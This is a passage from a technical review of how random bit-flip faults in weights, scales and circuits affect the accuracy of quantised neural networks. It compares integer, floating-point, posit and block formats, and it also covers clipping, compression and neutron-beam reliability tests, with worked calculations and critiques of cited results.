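These schemes have nearly identical error rates without faults, so fault-free tests alone would give an engineer little reason to prefer one. With faults, their error rates range from about 11% to the level of random guessing.

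The largest improvement came from giving each layer its own range. With one range for the whole network, the layer with the largest weights determines R, so a bit flip in a layer of small weights can change a weight by many times the largest value that layer normally contains.

Fitting the range to each layer's smallest and largest weights narrowed it further, but the error rose to 40.78%. The error fell to 17.00% when Stutz and colleagues kept that range but stored the weights as unsigned integers. They attribute the higher error to the top bit of the signed format, which marks a number as negative. When the range isn't centred on zero, a negative integer may not represent a negative weight. Changing the top bit from 0 to 1 also lowers the integer, whereas the same change in any other bit raises it.

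The arithmetic gives this explanation little support. Flipping the top bit moves the weight by half the range in both encodings, and flipping any given lower bit also moves it by the same amount in both. Chance in training may explain part of the gap, because the reported averages cover 50 random error patterns, not repeated training runs. In *Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance*, Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues trained one image classifier 20 times, changing only the random seed. With ordinary signed integers, the error rate at which the networks began to lose accuracy varied by up to a factor of four.

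Rounding had an even larger effect at 4 bits. Many programs convert a number to an integer by dropping its fractional part, so that 2.9 becomes 2. A 4-bit network that used this method had an error of 90.36% at p = 0.5%. Rounding to the nearest integer, with the same number of bits and the same limit on the size of the weights, reduced that to 7.71%. The clean error improved only from 5.81% to 5.29%.

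Stutz and colleagues suggest that a network learns to compensate for crude rounding during training, but that bit errors then magnify the inaccuracy. This doesn't explain why accuracy collapses so quickly as the error rate rises. An earlier version of the work, *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020), reports that the network without proper rounding already did no better than chance at a bit error rate of p = 0.01%, when only about 2,200 of its 22 million bits flip. Replicating the result with a different implementation would help show whether rounding matters this much.

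### Why clipping the weights helps

Weight clipping keeps every weight within a fixed range during training, such as −0.1 to 0.1 for a limit of 0.1. At 8 bits and p = 1%, Stutz and colleagues measured an error of 32.05% without clipping, 13.08% with a limit of 0.15, 8.93% with 0.1 and 7.18% with 0.05.

Limiting weights during training allows a smaller range, so each bit flip changes a weight by less. This alone doesn't explain the gain in robustness, because shrinking every weight by the same factor leaves the damage unchanged relative to the weights. Stutz and colleagues tested this on a network whose decisions don't depend on the overall scale of its weights. Its error at p = 1% was 35.25%, and 35.28% after they scaled down all its weights until the largest matched the largest in a network trained with a limit of 0.25. The network trained with that limit had an error of 16.09%.

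Clipping therefore works by changing how the weights are distributed. The standard training objective rewards high confidence, which requires a large gap between the score of the right class and the scores of the others. A few large weights can create much of that gap, but clipping limits their size, so the network has to combine many moderate weights instead. Stutz and colleagues found that clipped networks had fewer weights at zero and more close to the limit. This makes the standard deviation of the weights larger relative to the range, which brings the network closer to the evenly spread case in the calculation above. Each weight also contributes a smaller share of the score, so losing one changes the score less.

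If the pressure towards high confidence forces the network to use more weights, clipping should help less when that pressure is weaker. Stutz and colleagues trained networks with a target probability of 0.9 for the right class instead of 1. With a limit of 0.15, the error at p = 1% rose from 13.08% to 29.40%, as expected. With a tighter limit of 0.05, the effect nearly disappeared, and they report 7.18% for normal training and 7.30% for the lower target. Perhaps such a tight limit forces the network to use more weights even when the target is lower.

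Clipping can improve robustness without low precision, or even quantisation, during training. Stutz and colleagues trained some networks without quantisation and converted them to 8 bits afterwards. Clipping the weights at 0.1 reduced these networks' error at p = 1% from 30.58% to 9.80%. This fits the earlier finding of Merolla and colleagues that networks trained at high precision withstood binarisation better when their weights were clipped.

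A clipping limit that is too tight increases error. With a limit of 0.025, the network could no longer reach high confidence. Its clean error rose from 4.32% without clipping to 7.10%, and its error at p = 1% was 8.18%, higher than with a limit of 0.05.

### The same limit at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Stutz and colleagues used the same limits at several precisions, so their results are a fairly direct test of whether fewer bits help. The table gives the error at p = 1% on CIFAR-10.

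| Limit on the weights | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.05% | 50.45% | 97.81% |
| 0.15 | 13.08% | 14.61% | 15.92% |
| 0.1 | 8.93% | 10.62% | 13.06% |
| 0.05 | 7.18% | 7.86% | 8.13% |

In every row, lower precision gives a higher error. The 4-bit networks had about 220,000 flipped bits and the 8-bit ones 440,000, so halving the number of flips did not make them more robust. The limit on the weights mattered much more, reducing the error at 4 bits from 50.45% to 7.86%.

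Part of the difference in error between precisions existed before any bits flipped. With a limit of 0.1, the clean errors were 4.82%, 5.29% and 5.71%. Subtracting them leaves 4.1, 5.3 and 7.4 points of error due to the flips, in the proportions 1 to 1.30 to 1.79. The factors for the usual scale (1.35, 1.73 and 2.33) have nearly the same proportions, 1 to 1.28 to 1.72. Some of this agreement must be luck, since error need not rise in proportion to squared damage, and the match is looser at the other two limits. But the differences are in the direction the calculation predicts.

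A more flexible form of clipping, in which Stutz and colleagues gave each layer its own limit, nearly eliminated the difference between 8 and 4 bits. At p = 1%, the error was 7.04% at 8 bits and 7.34% at 4. The unclipped 3-bit network provides little evidence about the effect of faults, because it failed to train properly and had a clean error of 79.59%.

### Storing the sign separately

The choice of encoding can also reduce the damage from the most harmful bit flip. In two's complement, flipping the top bit turns a small positive weight into a large negative one, as when 0.05 became −0.15 in INT8. Sign-magnitude storage uses one bit for the sign and the rest for the absolute value, so the same flip turns 0.05 into −0.05.

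In two's complement, the top bit contributes pR² to the expected squared damage. In sign-magnitude storage, the sign bit contributes 4p times the mean square of the weights, because flipping it changes a weight by twice its size. The other bits contribute about pR²/3 in both formats. For normally distributed weights and a range of 4σ, sign-magnitude storage reduces the total from 21pσ² to 9.3pσ². With a range of 2σ, the total falls only from 5.3pσ² to 5.0pσ². The encoding therefore matters most when the range is much wider than it needs to be.

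Pyne and colleagues compared two's complement and sign-magnitude encoding in six networks that classified images or recognised spoken digits. For each network, they found the highest bit error rate that raised the classification error by less than 0.5% of its original value. Switching to sign-magnitude increased that rate by up to ten times without changing the number of bits. They also simulated perfect protection of the sign bit in two's complement by cancelling every flip that would have hit it. Sign-magnitude did as well as this protection in three of the networks and came within 20% of it in the other three.

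These networks had much wider ranges than their weights required. In one of the image classifiers, fewer than one weight in 10,000 was larger than half the maximum value. The formula predicts only a fourfold cut in squared damage in this situation, which doesn't fully explain a tenfold gain. Very large changes presumably harm a network more than their mean square suggests.

Sign-magnitude storage also made robustness more predictable. Among the identically trained classifiers, the error rate at which accuracy began to fall varied by a factor of up to 2.6, compared with a factor of four in two's complement.

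### Posits and floating-point numbers

Encoding matters more when a format has an exponent, which is why the worst bit flip does far more damage in BF16 than in FP16, although both use 16 bits. Posits, which John Gustafson and Isaac Yonemoto proposed in 2017 as a replacement for ordinary floating-point numbers, distribute the damage differently from both.

After the sign bit, a posit has a run of identical bits whose length sets a power of 16. One opposite bit ends the run, the next two bits set a power of 2, and the rest hold the fraction. Numbers close to 1 need a short run, which leaves more bits for the fraction and makes them more precise.

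A 16-bit posit stores 0.05 as 0 001 11 1001100110. Flipping the bit after the sign ends the run early and gives 14.4, whereas the top exponent flip in FP16 gives 3,276. But the sign bit is dangerous in a posit. The format represents negative numbers by taking the two's complement of the whole word, so a sign flip turns x into roughly −1/x. The weight 0.05 becomes −22.4, and 0.001 becomes about −1,000. A stored zero becomes "not a real", the posit equivalent of "not a number".

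The worst flip in FP16 changes 0.001 only to about 66. A flip can therefore do more damage in a posit than in FP16 when the weight is smaller than about 0.004, and a trained network has many weights that small. Posits do better for most weights between about 0.004 and 0.7. So although the two formats have the same number of bits, neither is safer for every weight.

### Shared scales

Shared scales affect robustness in two opposite ways. They help by giving each group of weights its own range, which limits the damage from flips in the weights themselves. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the largest in a layer of one million is typically about 5σ from zero, while the largest in a group of 128 is about 2.8σ from zero. For a quantiser that fits its range to the largest weight, the expected squared damage is therefore about 33pσ² with one scale for the layer and 10pσ² with one for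 each group, a threefold reduction at the same precision.

However, a bit flip can occur in the scale. If 128 weights share an FP16 scale, flipping the scale's top exponent bit multiplies all of them by 65,536.

The quantised network has 1/128 as many of these bits as an FP16 network with the same number of weights, but flipping one affects 128 weights instead of one. On average, the same number of weights grow by a factor of 65,536 in both networks. The quantised network is much more likely to escape damage altogether, however, because its damage comes from fewer flips. With a million weights and p = 10⁻⁵, the FP16 network would have an average of ten such flips. The quantised one would have an average of 0.08, which gives it a 92% chance of having none.

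Experiments that flip bits only in the stored integers, including those of Stutz and colleagues, do not measure the effect of bit errors in the scales. Their results describe integer networks whose scales are free of such errors.

### The reply from practice

Supporters of low precision can accept the fixed-range calculation and still object that engineers rarely hold the range fixed. Moving from FP32 or FP16 to integers reduces the number of bits and also removes the exponent, where bit flips are very damaging. Among the formats that chips offer, those with fewer bits often have a safer encoding too.

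The best range for an integer format also narrows as precision falls. With fewer codes, a wide range leaves larger gaps between them, so it becomes worthwhile to cut off the largest weights. For normally distributed weights, the range that minimises the total error from rounding and cutting off is about 3.9σ at 8 bits, 2.7σ at 4 bits and 2σ at 2 bits. If each network uses its best range, the expected squared damage is about 21pσ² at 8 bits, 9.6pσ² at 4, 5pσ² at 2 and 2.5pσ² at 1, so robustness improves with each reduction in precision, much as Bacellar and colleagues found.

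Training can also lead designers to use clipping when they use fewer bits. Stutz and colleagues could not train a usable 3-bit network without clipping, although an unclipped 8-bit network trained well. At p = 1%, the ordinary 8-bit network had an error of 32.05%, while a 3-bit network clipped at 0.05 had an error of 8.13%. A designer who compared these two could reasonably report that the network with fewer bits was more robust.

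But the same limit brings the 8-bit network down to 7.18%, so the designer could get the benefit without giving up precision. Low precision also does not guarantee a narrower range, because many quantisers fit the range to the largest weight, whatever the number of bits. Stutz and colleagues' unclipped networks used such ranges, and at p = 1% the 4-bit version misclassified 50.45% of the images and the 8-bit version 32.05%.

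## The view that compression makes each fault more harmful

In those unclipped networks, the 4-bit version lost more accuracy from half as many flips, so each flip must have done more harm. Some researchers expect compression in general to have this effect. A trained network has surplus bits that hardly affect a weight and surplus weights that hardly affect the output, so many random faults have little or no effect. Compression removes this surplus, which makes a fault in what remains more likely to hit something important. Similarly, one wrong bit in a plain text file changes a single letter, but in a compressed archive it can garble everything that follows.

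Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, claim that "quantization amplifies the impact of bit-flip faults" because each bit of a shorter number moves the weight further. They use this claim to explain why they ran their experiments on 8-bit language models, and they cite two papers on deliberate attacks and a survey of quantisation. They do not test the claim, since none of their experiments compares an 8-bit model with a 16-bit one. They also flipped only bits that an attack algorithm had selected for the harm they would do. One such flip cut the score of Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 61% to 3.2%. This result does not show what a random flip would do at 8 bits or any other precision.

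The claim that compression makes each fault more harmful has some support for integers, because at a fixed range the mean squared error caused by a bit flip doubles when precision drops from 8 bits to 4. The claim is doubtful for floating-point formats. *Not All Faults Are Equal* (2026) studied faults in the inputs to an open-source processor's floating-point unit during matrix multiplication. The resulting errors were largest in FP32 and smallest in FP8, and were larger in formats with a wider range.

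### Pruned, clustered and quantised networks

*Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, from about 2021, is the most direct test of the redundancy argument. Ribes, Malek and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden compressed three small image classifiers. LeNet-300-100 and LeNet-5 classify handwritten digits, and CaffeNet classifies CIFAR-10 photographs.

They combined three methods. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, here about nine tenths of all weights, and further training recovers most of the lost accuracy. Clustering sorts each layer's remaining weights into groups, at most 128 in this study. It stores one value per group in a table called a codebook and replaces each weight with an index into that table. Quantisation here meant using 4-bit integers in the two LeNets and 8-bit integers in CaffeNet.

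Ribes and colleagues then flipped one random bit in one layer, measured the loss of accuracy, and averaged it over 1,000 trials. The table gives the largest average loss for any layer, in percentage points. The quantised rows cover flips in weights or their indices. The 32-bit row covers every fault they tried on the original, pruned and clustered versions.

| Version | LeNet-300-100 | LeNet-5 | CaffeNet |
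|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, with or without pruning and clustering | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Quantised | 3.95 | 3.92 | 10.39 |
| Quantised and pruned | 5.12 | 17.84 | 40.50 |
| Quantised, pruned and clustered | 3.13 | 12.37 | 13.56 |

The paper's abstract gives two figures in one sentence, compression of up to 86.3 times and losses of up to 13.56 points, but they come from different networks. LeNet-300-100 was compressed 86.3 times and lost at most 3.13 points from a flip. The 13.56-point loss occurred in CaffeNet compressed 41.6 times. The largest loss, 40.50 points, occurred in a version of CaffeNet compressed only 34 times.

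Quantisation made the difference between almost no loss and a loss of several points. Pruning removed most of the weights but had no measurable effect at 32 bits, whereas in the quantised networks it increased the worst loss by a factor of 1.3 to 4.6. Clustering then reduced the loss in all three networks and made them smaller still, probably because a flipped index can only replace a weight with another codebook value, which the layer uses elsewhere. However, Ribes and colleagues assumed that the codebook itself was free of faults, and a flip there would change every weight in a group.

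Losses this large are hard to explain. The pruned and quantised CaffeNet scored 78.2% without faults, and guessing would score 10%. If the other flips did no harm, about 60% of flips would have to reduce the network to guessing for the average loss to reach 40.5 points. Yet half of the bits in an 8-bit integer move a weight by no more than a sixteenth of R. Flips that small could do so much damage only if the range were far wider than the weights, and the excess range would then be the cause of the damage.

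The clustered networks give another reason for doubt. Flipping an index bit swaps one codebook value for another, whether the codebook holds 32-bit numbers or quantised ones, so the damage should be similar. But in LeNet-5 it was at most 0.11 points with a 32-bit codebook and up to 12.37 points with a 4-bit one. Ribes and colleagues say they did not investigate the causes. Perhaps their software corrupted more than the one stored bit. I would not rely on the exact figures until someone repeats the experiment.

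They agree in direction with a study that Breier and colleagues summarise, in which 8-bit networks became more sensitive to flips as pruning increased, "presumably due to less redundancy in the parameters".

Bacellar and colleagues, by contrast, found that sparse networks withstood faults better than dense ones. But they compared networks with equal total storage, while Ribes and colleagues compared each pruned network with the larger one it came from and flipped a single bit in each, despite the difference in size. Pruning could easily make each flip more harmful than it was in the original network and still leave a network that withstands faults better than a small dense one.

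### Redundancy at a constant precision

Redundancy can also vary while precision stays the same. In *Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks*, Schorn, Elsken and colleagues (2019) used an evolutionary search to design image classifiers, and kept 50 for CIFAR-10 and 50 for German traffic signs. They stored all 100 at 8-bit precision and flipped bits in the activations, not the weights.

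To predict which designs would be fragile, they assumed that each neuron in a layer of n has, on average, 1/n of the layer's importance. Their index adds up these shares over all layers, giving more weight to those where the network's structure tends to spread errors. Calculating it requires no training or fault injection. At p = 0.3%, the index had a correlation of 0.74 with the proportion of CIFAR-10 images whose predicted class changed, and 0.90 for the traffic signs. Networks with narrow layers were more fragile, as expected from the redundancy argument.

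Small networks were not always fragile, though. The smallest traffic-sign network had 41,000 parameters and an index of 0.00065, while the network with the worst index, 0.0081, had 101,000 parameters. Schorn and colleagues conclude that a design can be both efficient and resilient.

Schorn and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the 8-bit range: fitting it to the largest value, and picking the step size that least disturbs each layer's output, which usually cuts off extreme values. Without faults the two were nearly equal, with errors of 5.66% and 5.63% in a typical CIFAR-10 network. At p = 0.5%, fitting the range to the largest value changed more predictions in most of the networks. They attribute this to a lower signal-to-noise ratio, because a few outliers stretch the range. Both methods use 8 bits, so the result supports the view that range matters and shows that discarding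 information can make a fault less harmful.

### Faults in scales and zero-points

The redundancy argument is on firmer ground with the numbers that many weights share. In a quantised layer with scale S and zero-point Z, a neuron computes

y = S × Σ xᵢ(wᵢ − Z).

A flip in one stored integer wᵢ changes one term of the sum. A flip in Z shifts every weight by the same amount, and a flip in S multiplies the whole sum. Bacellar and colleagues show that random errors in the weights and the zero-point give the sum a variance of

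Σ xᵢ² Var(wᵢ′) + (Σ xᵢ)² Var(Z′),

where the primes mark the corrupted values. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, the first term is 1,000 times the variance of a weight and the second is a million times the variance of the zero-point. With equal variances, one unreliable zero-point contributes a thousand times as much as all the unreliable weights together. Errors in separate weights partly cancel, but the shifts from a faulty zero-point all go the same way, and inputs that have passed through ReLU are never negative.

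A fault that affects a whole layer equally can still be harmless. If the last layer has a single scale, multiplying it by a positive factor multiplies every class's score, and the highest score stays highest unless biases or an overflow change the order. A zero-point fault there adds the same amount to every score, which also preserves the order. A fault in the scale of a small block can change the order because it distorts only some terms of a sum.

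To show that such faults are rare, Bacellar and colleagues count bits. For n weights of B_w bits that share a zero-point of B_Z bits and a scale of B_S bits, the shared proportion of the stored bits is

(B_Z + B_S) / (nB_w + B_Z + B_S).

This is also the chance that a randomly placed flip lands in a shared number. The chance is tiny if one scale serves a layer of a million weights, which is the arrangement they have in mind. It grows as the weights get shorter, because nB_w shrinks while the shared numbers stay the same length. It grows further when engineers use smaller groups to recover the accuracy that short weights lose.

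| Layout | Shared bits | Shared proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 weights of 8 bits, 32-bit scale, 8-bit zero-point | 40 | 0.0005% |
| 128 weights of 8 bits, 16-bit scale, 4-bit zero-point | 20 | 1.9% |
| 128 weights of 4 bits, 16-bit scale, 4-bit zero-point | 20 | 3.8% |
| 32 weights of 4 bits, 8-bit scale (MXFP4) | 8 | 5.9% |
| 16 weights of 4 bits, 8-bit scale (NVFP4) | 8 | 11.1% |

### Four-bit block formats

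The last two rows describe formats that current AI chips support in hardware. MXFP4 is defined in the Open Compute Project's *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (2023), which AMD, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies developed together. Its shared scale is always a power of two, and each value is a 4-bit float that can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign (*CertiSum*, 2026). NVFP4 uses the same 4-bit floats. Its block scales are 8-bit floating-point numbers, and one 32-bit scale covers the whole tensor, the full array of numbers (NVIDIA, *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*). Neither format has a zero-point. *Golden Ruler* (2026) gives the storage as 4.25 bits per value for MXFP4 and 4.50 for NVFP4, which agrees with the proportions in the table.

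The scale in MXFP4 consists entirely of exponent bits. A block whose largest weight is 0.08 would normally have a scale of 2⁻⁶, stored as 01111001. Flipping the top bit multiplies all 32 weights in the block by 2¹²⁸. Flipping any of the next four bits divides them by at least 256, which leaves them close to zero. Flipping one of the last three bits multiplies the weights by 16, multiplies them by 4, or halves them, respectively. Even halving a block causes twice the total squared error of an average sign flip in a single weight, and doubling it would cause eight times as much.

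NVFP4 has nearly twice the proportion of scale bits, but its block scales have only four exponent bits and cannot exceed 448. No exponent flip can change a block scale by more than a factor of 256. If the quantiser sets the 32-bit scale so that the block with the largest weights gets a scale of 448, a flipped block scale can't produce a weight larger than the largest one already in the tensor, unless the flip produces the code for "not a number". The worst case for a block scale is therefore much milder in NVFP4, even though more of its bits are exposed, again because of the format's range. A flip in the 32-bit scale can still ruin the whole tensor, but there is only one such number to protect.

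### A processor with shared exponents

*From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies faults in a processor that uses block floating-point. In this format, each number in a block has its own sign and mantissa, but they all share the exponent of the largest number. The mantissas of smaller numbers are shifted right to compensate, which adds leading zeros. The processor can then multiply and add the mantissas as integers and handle the exponents once per block.

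Zhang and colleagues injected temporary and permanent faults into the registers and memory latches of a detailed circuit model. They tested the language models in a software simulator because the models were too large for their prototype. They defined the fault rate as the number of faults in one run divided by the number of bits in the system. The networks performed normally below a rate of 10⁻⁹. Image classifiers deteriorated gradually as the rate rose, but every language model they tested failed completely above 10⁻⁸. They conclude that the format has no intrinsic resilience.

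In memories and buffers, mantissa faults rarely made a network fail, and exponent faults caused most of the damage. In the arithmetic circuits, an exponent fault caused much larger errors than it would in ordinary floating-point, because it rescales a whole block in one direction and the errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

Mantissa faults in these circuits were also more harmful than in ordinary floating-point, mainly in the top five bits of the 22-bit register for intermediate results. This is because of the leading zeros. If a result begins with ten zeros and a fault turns the first into a 1, the number grows by a factor of about a thousand. Protecting only the shared exponent therefore leaves the circuits vulnerable to these mantissa faults.

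The design checks the mantissas with a checksum. It adds up the rows of one matrix, sends the total through the multiplier as an extra row, and compares the result with the sum of the ordinary results. Integer arithmetic involves no rounding, so the two agree exactly unless a fault has occurred. The exponent adders have spare time while the mantissas are still being processed, so they do every addition twice, with the operands paired differently, and the design compares the answers. The circuits that convert numbers into and out of the format take up only 0.2% of the processor, and the design duplicates them.

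These checks detected more than 98% of errors and slowed the processor by 3.55% on average. In a version with a 128 × 128 array of multipliers, they increased the area by 1.3% to 1.8% and the power by about 3%. In a 16 × 16 version, they increased the area by 9% to 17% and the power by over 22%. The checks only detect faults, so the rest of the system has to handle recovery.

### The cost of protecting shared numbers

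Supporters of low precision can reply that shared numbers are few, so a designer can protect them with little overhead and leave the weights unprotected. The integer theorem of Bacellar and colleagues implies that the remaining errors would then be bounded.

The reply holds for storage even when blocks are small. The usual error-correcting code adds one check bit for every eight bits of data, so protecting only the scales increases total storage by 0.7% for MXFP4 and 1.4% for NVFP4. But the scales are few only relative to the weights. A model with 70 billion weights has about 2.2 billion scales in MXFP4 and 4.4 billion in NVFP4.

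The code also protects less well at higher error rates. At p = 10⁻⁵, about one protected word in 4 million has two or more flips, which is too many for the code to correct. At p = 1%, the rate that Stutz and colleagues considered for low-voltage chips, 16% of protected words do. Leaving the scales unprotected would be little better, since 7.7% would contain a flip. A chip running at that rate would have to keep its scales in more reliable memory.

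Protecting calculations from faults takes more hardware when blocks are small. Zhang and colleagues use one shared exponent for each row or column of a matrix. They estimate that splitting the rows and columns of a 128 × 128 matrix into blocks of four would improve model performance by about 2% but raise the hardware overhead of checking from about 1/128 to about 1/4. If the overhead is inversely proportional to block size, as those figures suggest, it would be about 3% for blocks of 32 and 6% for blocks of 16.

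In some compression methods, every stored bit affects several weights. Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, build on a method that stores eight weights in 32 bits, as a 16-bit seed, three 4-bit coefficients and a 4-bit exponent. A simple circuit expands the seed into three patterns of pseudo-random numbers, and the decoder multiplies each pattern by its coefficient and adds the results. Each of the 32 bits affects all eight weights, so a designer who wants to protect the shared numbers has to protect everything stored. Ren and colleagues present the wider damage as a security benefit because it should make tampering easier to notice, but they measured the damage without testing detection.

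The damage from random flips may nevertheless be moderate. A flipped seed bit replaces the eight weights with unrelated ones of roughly the same size, so each has an expected squared error of about 2σ². With 16 seed bits, the expected error is 32pσ² per weight, compared with 21pσ² for ordinary 4-bit integers with a range of 4σ. Flips in the coefficients and exponent would add to the 32pσ².

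## Whether noise is counted per bit, per fault or per chip

Bacellar and colleagues gave every stored bit the same chance of flipping and found that lower precision made networks more robust. Ribes and colleagues flipped one bit in each network and found that the quantised ones lost more accuracy. Both findings can be right, because the dispute is partly about what to hold equal in a comparison: the error rate per bit, the number of faults, or the radiation reaching the whole chip.

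### One network, three counts

A network of 10 million weights needs 80 million bits of memory when quantised to 8 bits and 40 million when quantised to 4 bits over the same range, from −R to R. If each bit flips with probability 10⁻⁶, the 8-bit version gets 80 flips on average and the 4-bit version 40. The mean squared change in a weight per flip is R²/6 at 8 bits and R²/3 at 4 bits, so the total squared change is the same for both.

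If each version gets exactly one bit flip, the 4-bit network's smaller memory no longer helps. Its expected squared damage is twice that of the 8-bit network, because the flip has a one-in-four chance of hitting a weight's top bit, compared with one in eight at 8 bits.

Radiation hits a chip's other circuits too. Suppose that 80 of every 100 upsets on the 8-bit chip hit the weight memory, 10 the multipliers, and 10 the control logic, which directs the other circuits. At 4 bits the weight memory shrinks to half its size. The multipliers shrink to about a quarter, because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the precision. The control logic stays the same size. In the same radiation, the 4-bit chip gets 40 + 2.5 + 10 = 52.5 upsets for every 100 on the 8-bit chip. But the total damage to the weights is unchanged, and the control logic fails as often as before. If most weight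 flips are harmless and most control faults are harmful, the chip's failure rate hardly improves.

Designers may also use the saved memory for a larger network. At 4 bits, 20 million weights fit in the space that 10 million take at 8 bits. The last row of the table covers the case where the designer also doubles the number of multipliers to keep the same speed.

| | 8 bits, 10 million weights | 4 bits, 10 million weights | 4 bits, 20 million weights |
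|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bits | 80 million | 40 million | 80 million |
| Flips at p = 10⁻⁶ | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Total squared damage at p = 10⁻⁶ | 13.3R² | 13.3R² | 26.7R² |
| The same, per million weights | 1.33R² | 1.33R² | 1.33R² |
| Squared damage from one flip, per million weights | 0.017R² | 0.033R² | 0.017R² |
| Upsets on the whole chip | 100 | 52.5 | 95 |

The larger network has twice the total damage of the smaller 4-bit one, but also twice as many weights to carry the signal. If its weights fill the range in the same way, the ratio of error to signal should be about the same, and the network keeps whatever clean accuracy it gains from its size. With a single flip, it matches the 8-bit network, because the flip does twice as much damage as it would in the 8-bit network, but among twice as many weights.

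The designer gives up the lower number of bit flips. This loss matters most where one flip can ruin a network, as in floating-point formats or the exponent of a shared scale, because doubling the number of dangerous bits roughly doubles the chance that one of them will flip.

### Error rates and numbers of flips in Ares

The choice of count can change a comparison between networks by a factor of hundreds. *Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) injected faults into the weights of six networks that classified images or spoken digits, and looked for the highest bit error rate that left each network's accuracy unchanged. All six used the same 16-bit fixed-point format, with 3 bits before the binary point and 13 after it. The limit was 4 × 10⁻⁹ for VGG16, a large ImageNet classifier, and 6 × 10⁻⁶ for a small network that reads handwritten digits, so by this measure the small network was 1,500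 times as robust.

But VGG16 had about 135 million weights, and the small network about 600,000. At the highest error rate each could tolerate, about 9 bits flipped in VGG16 and 58 in the small network, which is less than a sevenfold difference. Most of the difference in tolerable error rate therefore came from size. Task difficulty may explain some of the rest, since VGG16 had to choose among 1,000 categories and the small network among 10 digits. In their statistical study of soft errors, Huang and colleagues varied the number of categories for one classifier from 2 to 1,000 and found that accuracy fell faster with more categories.

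Reagen and colleagues also gave each network the shortest format that did not reduce its clean accuracy. Another digit classifier needed only 8 bits, 2 before the point and 6 after it, and in that format it tolerated ten times the error rate of its 16-bit version. With half as many bits, it withstood five times as many flips at that rate, so the smaller number of bits can't explain the gain. Reagen and colleagues attribute it to having one fewer bit before the point, which halved the range, and say that removing surplus bits after the point mattered less. The fixed-range formula predicts a fourfold gain from halving the range, which is only part of the tenfold improvement.

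Huang and colleagues set out to reconcile two studies. In *Ares*, accuracy dropped at an error rate of 10⁻⁷, while in a 2021 study by Elbruz Ozen and Alex Orailoglu it dropped at 10⁻⁵. The 2021 study was about a method of narrowing a network's numerical range, which fits the explanation that quantisation settings caused the gap. In Huang and colleagues' model, the error relative to the signal is proportional to the range and to the square root of the bit error rate, so a hundredfold gap in error rates would require a tenfold difference in range.

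The explanation is plausible, but Huang and colleagues did not repeat the two experiments with matched settings. *Ares* found a 1,500-fold spread among networks that shared one format, so a difference in network size could just as easily produce a hundredfold gap.

Reagen and colleagues checked their simulation against a real chip running a small digit classifier. They lowered the voltage of its weight memory, counted the wrong bits and measured how many images the network misclassified. The simulated error differed from the measured error by 12% on average. Random bit flips in software can evidently reproduce hardware behaviour when only the weight memory is faulty.

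### Measuring failures in a neutron beam

In radiation tests, the hardware determines how many faults occur and where. At ground level most radiation faults come from neutrons that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. Only about 13 of them cross each square centimetre per hour at sea level, so researchers put a running chip in a beam roughly a hundred million times as intense. *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability* (Libano, Rech and colleagues, 2021) reports giving chips the equivalent of about 3 million years of natural exposure in 64 hours.

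The basic result of such a test is a cross-section, the number of errors divided by the fluence, which is the number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre. The result is an area, and it can be read as the size of the target that a neutron has to hit to cause an error. Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, counted 492 flipped bits in a network's weight memory after a fluence of 1.18 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre, which gives

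σ = 492 / (1.18 × 10¹¹) = 4.17 × 10⁻⁹ cm².

Multiplying the cross-section by the natural flux gives a failure rate. For this memory at sea level, the rate is 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ flips per hour, or one flip in about 2,100 years. Engineers usually express it as failures per billion hours of operation, which is 54 here. The network used only 10,240 of the memory's 262,144 bits, so about 4% of the flips could affect it.

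Many faults that reach a network's output leave its answer unchanged. Researchers call an error critical if it changes the answer and tolerable if it only changes the output scores. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues, 2021) tested the image classifier ResNet-50 in a neutron beam. The beam was intense enough to cause about 0.7 new upsets per run, on top of older ones that had not been cleared. Of 5,896 runs, 49% had tolerable errors and only 0.78% had critical ones.

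The definition of failure can therefore matter more than any design choice. *Single Event Effects Assessment of UltraScale+ MPSoC Systems under Atmospheric Radiation* (2023) estimates that a neural-network accelerator at 40,000 feet has a mean time to failure of 4 months, or 87 months if tolerable errors don't count as failures.

Speed also enters the calculation. A chip that finishes each run sooner gives neutrons less time to interfere with it. The average number of runs between failures is

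1 / (σ × f × t),

where f is the neutron flux and t is the time that one run takes.

### What lower precision changed

Libano and colleagues used this method to compare FP32, FP16 and INT8 versions of a small digit classifier, all with 95% accuracy. The classifiers ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a designer can rewire by loading a new configuration. Because the designer builds only the circuits that the network needs, lower precision makes the design smaller. The FP16 version used about 40% less of the chip's resources than the FP32 version, and the INT8 version used 64% less.

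The cross-section for all output errors fell by 22% in FP16 and 72% in INT8, but a larger share of the remaining errors changed the answer. The last column below is the cross-section multiplied by that share, with the FP32 cross-section for all errors set to 100.

| Version | All output errors | Share that changed the answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 100 | 7% | 7 |
| FP16 | 78 | 18% | 14 |
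| INT8 | 28 | 15% | 4 |

INT8 still does best, but its advantage over FP32 shrinks from 72% to about 40%. FP16 produced fewer errors than FP32 but roughly twice as many wrong answers. Libano and colleagues note that the sign and exponent make up 28% of the bits in FP32 and 37.5% in FP16, so a random flip in FP16 is more likely to be serious. But that proportion is only a third higher in FP16, while the share of errors that caused wrong answers more than doubled, so something else, perhaps chance, must have contributed.

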